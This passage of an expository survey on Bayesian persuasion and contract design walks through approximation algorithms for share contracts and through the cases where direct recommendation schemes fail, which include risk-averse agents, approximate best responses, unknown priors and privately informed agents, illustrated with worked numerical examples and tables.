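| 25% | $500 | easy jobs | $630 |
| 30% | $600 | easy jobs and 1/3 of hard ones | $672 |
| 35% | $700 | easy jobs and 8/9 of hard ones | $754 |
| 40% | $800 | all jobs | $720 |
| *35.7%* | *$714* | *all jobs* | *$771* |

The algorithm picks 35 percent and loses about $17 per job. It can never lose more than one step of the grid, which is $100 here. With a 1 percent step, it would choose $720 and lose about $3.

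The guarantee comes from rounding the best share *up* to the next point on the grid, the same step that limited the number of signals. Rounding down without changing the signals can remove the freelancer's incentive to work hard. If the company said nothing about the job and rounded the bonus down from $714 to $700, the freelancer would coast on every job, and the company's profit would fall to $234. The algorithm does well at $700 only because it recomputes the signals for each share.

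If each signal can carry its own share, the algorithm can't try every combination, since 21 shares and a hundred signals would give 21¹⁰⁰ of them. Castiglioni and Chen instead create one signal for every pair of a share and an action, such as "work for 25 percent" or "work for 50 percent". This fixes the payments in advance, so one linear program can decide how often to send each signal in each state. Signals with the same share and action can be merged, so about *n*/ε signals are enough, apart from the error from rounding the shares. With ten actions, a hundred states and steps of 1 percent, there are 1,010 signals and 101,000 unknowns, which is large but manageable.

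For the company, even the 5 percent grid is fine enough, because it contains the 25 and 50 percent shares that full revelation uses. With this grid, the program has 42 signals and finds the optimum of $780.

Castiglioni and Chen say it is unclear whether a best scheme always exists when each signal has its own share, but the limit of one signal per state implies that it does. A scheme is then a finite list of probabilities and shares, all between 0 and 1. If we fix the action that follows each signal, profit is continuous in these numbers and the obedience constraints are weak inequalities. The feasible schemes therefore form a closed and bounded set, on which profit reaches its maximum. The same argument works for any signal-dependent contract with a limit on payments. Without a limit, payments can grow for ever, as in the three-state example.

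These algorithms cover every project that either succeeds or fails, as long as failure is worth nothing. Dütting and colleagues note in their survey that the best contract is then a share of the reward. Castiglioni and Chen's counterexample to direct schemes has two outcomes, so its bonuses of 7.14 and 6.25 are equivalent to 71.4 and 62.5 percent of the reward. Direct schemes therefore also fail for signal-dependent shares, although the problem is easy to approximate.

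With more than two outcomes, restricting the contract to a share can substantially reduce the principal's earnings. In the survey's example with three actions, the principal earns 3 from the best share and 3.5 from the best contract. The survey reports that with *n* actions the best contract can earn up to *n* times as much as the best share. The survey's results are for a known state.

### The classes side by side

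The table gives the results for one agent. In November 2026, Dütting and colleagues still named Castiglioni and Chen's paper as the most relevant work on computation. Their algorithm, with its factor of 3.081, is for teams. The entries on whether a best scheme exists for signal-dependent contracts and signal-dependent shares rest on the arguments above, not on Castiglioni and Chen's proofs.

| Contract | Are direct schemes enough? | Does a best scheme always exist? | How hard is it to compute? |
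|---|---|---|---|
| State-dependent | yes | no, unless payments have a limit | any accuracy in polynomial time |
| Signal-dependent | no | no, unless payments have a limit | NP-hard to get within 0.021; quasi-polynomial scheme if payments have a limit |
| Single | yes | yes | NP-hard to get within about 0.03 percent |
| Signal-dependent share | no | yes | any accuracy ε in time polynomial in 1/ε |
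| Single share | yes | yes | any accuracy ε in time polynomial in 1/ε |

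## Where else do direct recommendations fall short?

Payment is one of several things that break the merging proof. Castiglioni and Chen point out that researchers had already seen similar failures in persuasion without money, in models where the principal guards against mistakes. The proof requires the agent's gain from obeying to be linear in her beliefs. It also assumes that each signal leads to one action and that the principal knows which action.

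### Agents who dislike uncertainty

The ticket buyer studied by Anunrojwong and colleagues, who buys after each of three signals but not after their merger, violates linearity.

*Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) shows how to repair direct recommendations for agents who judge an action by the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. For such an agent, the value of an action is the largest of several linear functions of her belief, at most one for each payoff the action can give. If two signals make the same action best and the same linear function largest, the principal can merge them as usual. The principal therefore needs at most one signal for each pair of an action and a linear function, which is at most 1,000 signals for ten actions and a hundred states. According to the paper, there may be no such repair for other attitudes to risk.

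### Agents who settle for nearly the best action

Optimal schemes tend to leave the agent almost indifferent, which makes them fragile. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give the example of a seller whose apples are good one time in three. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller recommends every good apple and 49.9 percent of the bad ones, and the buyer is barely willing to follow. If the buyer thinks only 32 percent of apples are good, he never buys.

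Yang and Zhang therefore let the agent choose any action whose expected payoff to her is less than a tolerance δ below that of her best action. The principal assumes that she will choose whichever of these actions is worst for the principal.

In the courtroom example, if the judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability *q*, her payoff from convicting is 2*q* − 1 higher than from acquitting. With a tolerance of 0.1, the prosecutor can be sure of a conviction only if *q* is at least 0.55. The judge then convicts 0.3 ÷ 0.55, or about 55 percent, of defendants instead of 60 percent. A direct scheme is still enough to achieve this.

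Direct recommendations are not enough in Yang and Zhang's main example, which has three states and two actions. To illustrate, a dispatcher knows which part of a machine has failed, and a technician has time to replace only part A or part B. Each has failed with probability 0.4. With probability 0.2 the fault is elsewhere and neither replacement helps. Both get 1 if the technician replaces the failed part and 0 otherwise, so their interests are identical.

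If the tolerance is 1, the technician rules out a replacement only when it is worse than the other by 1, which requires him to be certain which part has failed.

- **Three signals.** The dispatcher tells him the truth: A, B or elsewhere. He replaces the right part whenever there is one, and the dispatcher earns 0.8.
- **Two signals.** At least one signal now covers more than one state, and after that signal he may replace either part. There is then always one part that he might replace after *both* signals. That part has failed only 40 percent of the time, so the dispatcher can't count on more than 0.4.

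The dispatcher would do just as well to say nothing.

Part of the merging proof still holds in this example. After "the fault is elsewhere", the technician is willing to replace A because both parts are equally useless. Replacing A is therefore still the best action if the dispatcher merges this signal with "A has failed". But the dispatcher also needs B to be unacceptable, which depends on A's lead over B. That lead is 1 after "A has failed" and 0 after "the fault is elsewhere", and the merged signal averages the two. The average is below the tolerance, so the dispatcher can no longer be sure of the right repair when A has failed.

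A tolerance of 1 is extreme, since it covers the whole range of payoffs. Suppose the dispatcher splits the "elsewhere" cases evenly between "replace A" and "replace B". The named part has failed with probability 0.8 and the other part never has, so the technician follows the advice if his tolerance is 0.8 or less. In that case, two signals lose nothing. Now let ε be the probability that the fault is elsewhere. For two signals to be safe, the leads they create must average at least δ, but that average can't exceed 1 − ε. Two signals therefore earn the full 1 − ε if δ is at most 1 − ε, and only half of it if δ is higher. With a tolerance of 0.1, two signals fall short only if more than 90 percent of faults are elsewhere, and the loss is then less than 0.05.

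Yang and Zhang write that direct schemes fail to achieve "any nontrivial approximation ratios", but they prove a loss of a factor of 2. With two actions and no negative payoffs, the loss can't be larger. The best scheme needs at most three signals: one after which only A is acceptable, one after which only B is, and one after which both are. Let these contribute *V*(A), *V*(B) and *V*(both) to the principal's payoff, with *V*(A) at least *V*(B). The principal can merge the last two signals and keep at least *V*(A), or merge the first two and keep at least *V*(B) + *V*(both). These amounts add up to the whole payoff, so one of them is at least half. The example doesn't settle how large the loss can be with more actions.

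Yang and Zhang also prove a weaker merging result. Two signals can be merged if they have the same best action and the same full list of acceptable actions. Merging may benefit the principal, because the agent can no longer pick a different harmful action after each signal. With *n* actions, this leaves at most *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ signals, or 5,120 for ten actions. They give polynomial-time algorithms for problems with few actions or few states, but an exact polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem would imply P = NP. They show this using the problem of choosing half of a list of numbers so that the chosen numbers sum to zero. Each number becomes a state, and the principal does best with a signal that covers exactly the states in such a half.

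*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) had found the same difficulty in games where a leader commits to a randomised strategy and a follower responds, as when a guard announces how often he patrols each gate. If the follower always chooses a best response, the leader solves one linear program for each response it might want. If the follower may choose any response close enough to the best, the leader has to sort its strategies by the whole set of acceptable responses, and the number of programs grows exponentially. Finding a strategy within 1/(2*n*) of the best is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of responses.

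The leader's loss from the follower's mistakes can still be small. Suppose that for every response, the leader has some strategy that makes that response better for the follower than any other by a margin Δ. Gan and colleagues show that the leader then loses at most δ/Δ, by mixing a little of that strategy into its usual one. With a tolerance δ of 0.05 and a margin Δ of 0.5, the loss is at most 0.1, on payoffs between 0 and 1. The principal in a persuasion problem can't mix so freely, because the posteriors have to average to the prior. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, find a condition under which the principal also loses little, but without such a condition the loss can be large.

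### A principal who doesn't know the prior

Sometimes the agent knows how common each state is and the principal doesn't. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a principal who has seen only how often people took each action in the past, not what they had been told. The principal considers every prior that could have produced this record and chooses the scheme with the highest guaranteed payoff across those priors.

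If a court convicts 40 percent of defendants, for example, between 20 and 70 percent may be guilty. The prosecutor should plan for 20 percent and recommend convicting every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent, because a higher share of guilty defendants only makes the judge more willing to follow the recommendation. With two states there is a single worst prior, so a direct scheme is enough.

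With three states there may be no single worst prior. Suppose a product can be bad, neutral or good for a customer, who gets a payoff of −1, 0 or 1 respectively from buying it. The shop earns 1 from each sale and knows only that half of its past customers bought. If *b*, *n* and *g* are the probabilities of the three states, this purchase record is possible whenever 2*b* + *n* and *n* + 2*g* are both at least 1/2.

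With only two signals, the shop can't guarantee more than 1/4:

- If it sometimes sends each signal when the product is bad, suppose the prior is *b* = 1/2, *n* = 1/2, *g* = 0. Either signal then leaves the customer fearing a loss with no hope of a gain, and he never buys.
- If it sends only one signal when the product is bad, suppose the prior is *b* = 3/4, *n* = 0, *g* = 1/4. He doesn't buy after that signal, and the other appears at most a quarter of the time.

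The shop can guarantee 1/4 by recommending everything that isn't bad. But Rosenthal finds a better scheme with three signals:

| Signal | Bad | Neutral | Good | When does the customer buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid" | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | never |
| "Harmless" | 0 | 1 | 0 | always (he is indifferent) |
| "Promising" | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | if *g* is at least *b*/6 |

If *g* is at least *b*/6, the shop sells after both "harmless" and "promising", and the lowest possible sales rate is 3/8. Otherwise it sells only after "harmless", so its sales rate is *n*, which must be above 3/10 given the record. The scheme therefore guarantees a sales rate of 3/10. The shop can raise this guarantee to 11/32, or about 0.34, by calling bad products "promising" one time in eight instead of one in six.

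When *g* is large enough, "harmless" and "promising" lead to the same action, and a shop that knew *g* could merge the two signals in that case. But if *g* is too small, the customer doesn't buy after the merged signal, and the shop also loses the sales it would have made after "harmless". The shop doesn't know whether *g* is large enough, so it keeps the signals separate.

### Agents with private information

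Direct recommendations can also fall short when the agent has private information about herself or the state. Suppose a product suits customers with probability 0.6. Keen customers, who are 60 percent of the total, buy if they think this probability is at least 0.4. The rest are cautious and buy only if they think it is at least 0.8. The shop can send two signals equally often, one leading to a posterior of 0.4 and the other to 0.8. It then sells to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80 percent of customers. Keen customers buy after either signal, but if the shop merged the two, the posterior would be 0.6 and only keen customers would buy.

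The word "buy" doesn't fully describe a signal when different customers respond to it differently. The revelation principle survives if each signal names an action for every type of agent, such as "keen customers buy, cautious ones don't". If two signals carry the same list of actions, the merging proof works for each type separately. But the number of possible lists can be large. With ten actions and five types, there are 10⁵, or 100,000.

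Asking the agent for her type shortens these lists. In Candogan and Strack's (2021) *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, each agent reports a type and then receives a private recommendation. With ten actions and five types, this scheme needs only ten recommendations for each reported type, or 50 in total. But it must deter an agent from lying about her type and then ignoring the recommendation. If the principal instead gives every type the same information, it may earn as little as 1/*k* of the best payoff, where *k* is the number of types. According to Candogan and Strack, earlier work found that asking brings no benefit when a single agent has only two actions.

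The principal can't always ask agents what they know. Vurankaya and Topcu consider customers who have read a review site that the seller can't see. A direct recommendation would then have to list an action for each possible review, and with two actions and 20 possible reviews there are 2²⁰ such lists, or about a million. Most of them never occur, and one signal per state is still enough for the best scheme, but the seller has to find the right signals. They note that this is the same problem as one in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024), which proves that it is NP-hard.

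### How the causes compare

With signal-dependent bonuses, and with the ticket buyer, the obedience constraints of two signals don't add up to the constraint of the merged signal. In the other cases they do, but the principal can't learn everything it needs to know about how the agent will respond from the name of one action.

| Cause | What a signal has to specify | Best direct scheme in the example | Better scheme |
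|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus varies with the signal | action and contract | 6.5 (*d* = 1/4) | 6.509 |
| Agent dislikes uncertainty | action and the state she bets on | 0.375 | 1 |
| Agent accepts nearly best actions | best action and all acceptable ones | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Principal doesn't know the prior | an action for each possible prior | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The payment example has by far the smallest gap, partly because of the numbers chosen for it. In the earlier example with almost hopeless jobs and a few easy ones, the best direct scheme lost 27 percent, about the same share as the shop loses here by using two signals. Still, money gives the principal a remedy that it lacks in the other cases. If merging two signals makes the agent unwilling to work, the principal can raise the bonus until she is willing again, and it loses only the extra rent. The ticket seller has no bonus to raise, so he sells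 no tickets after the merger.
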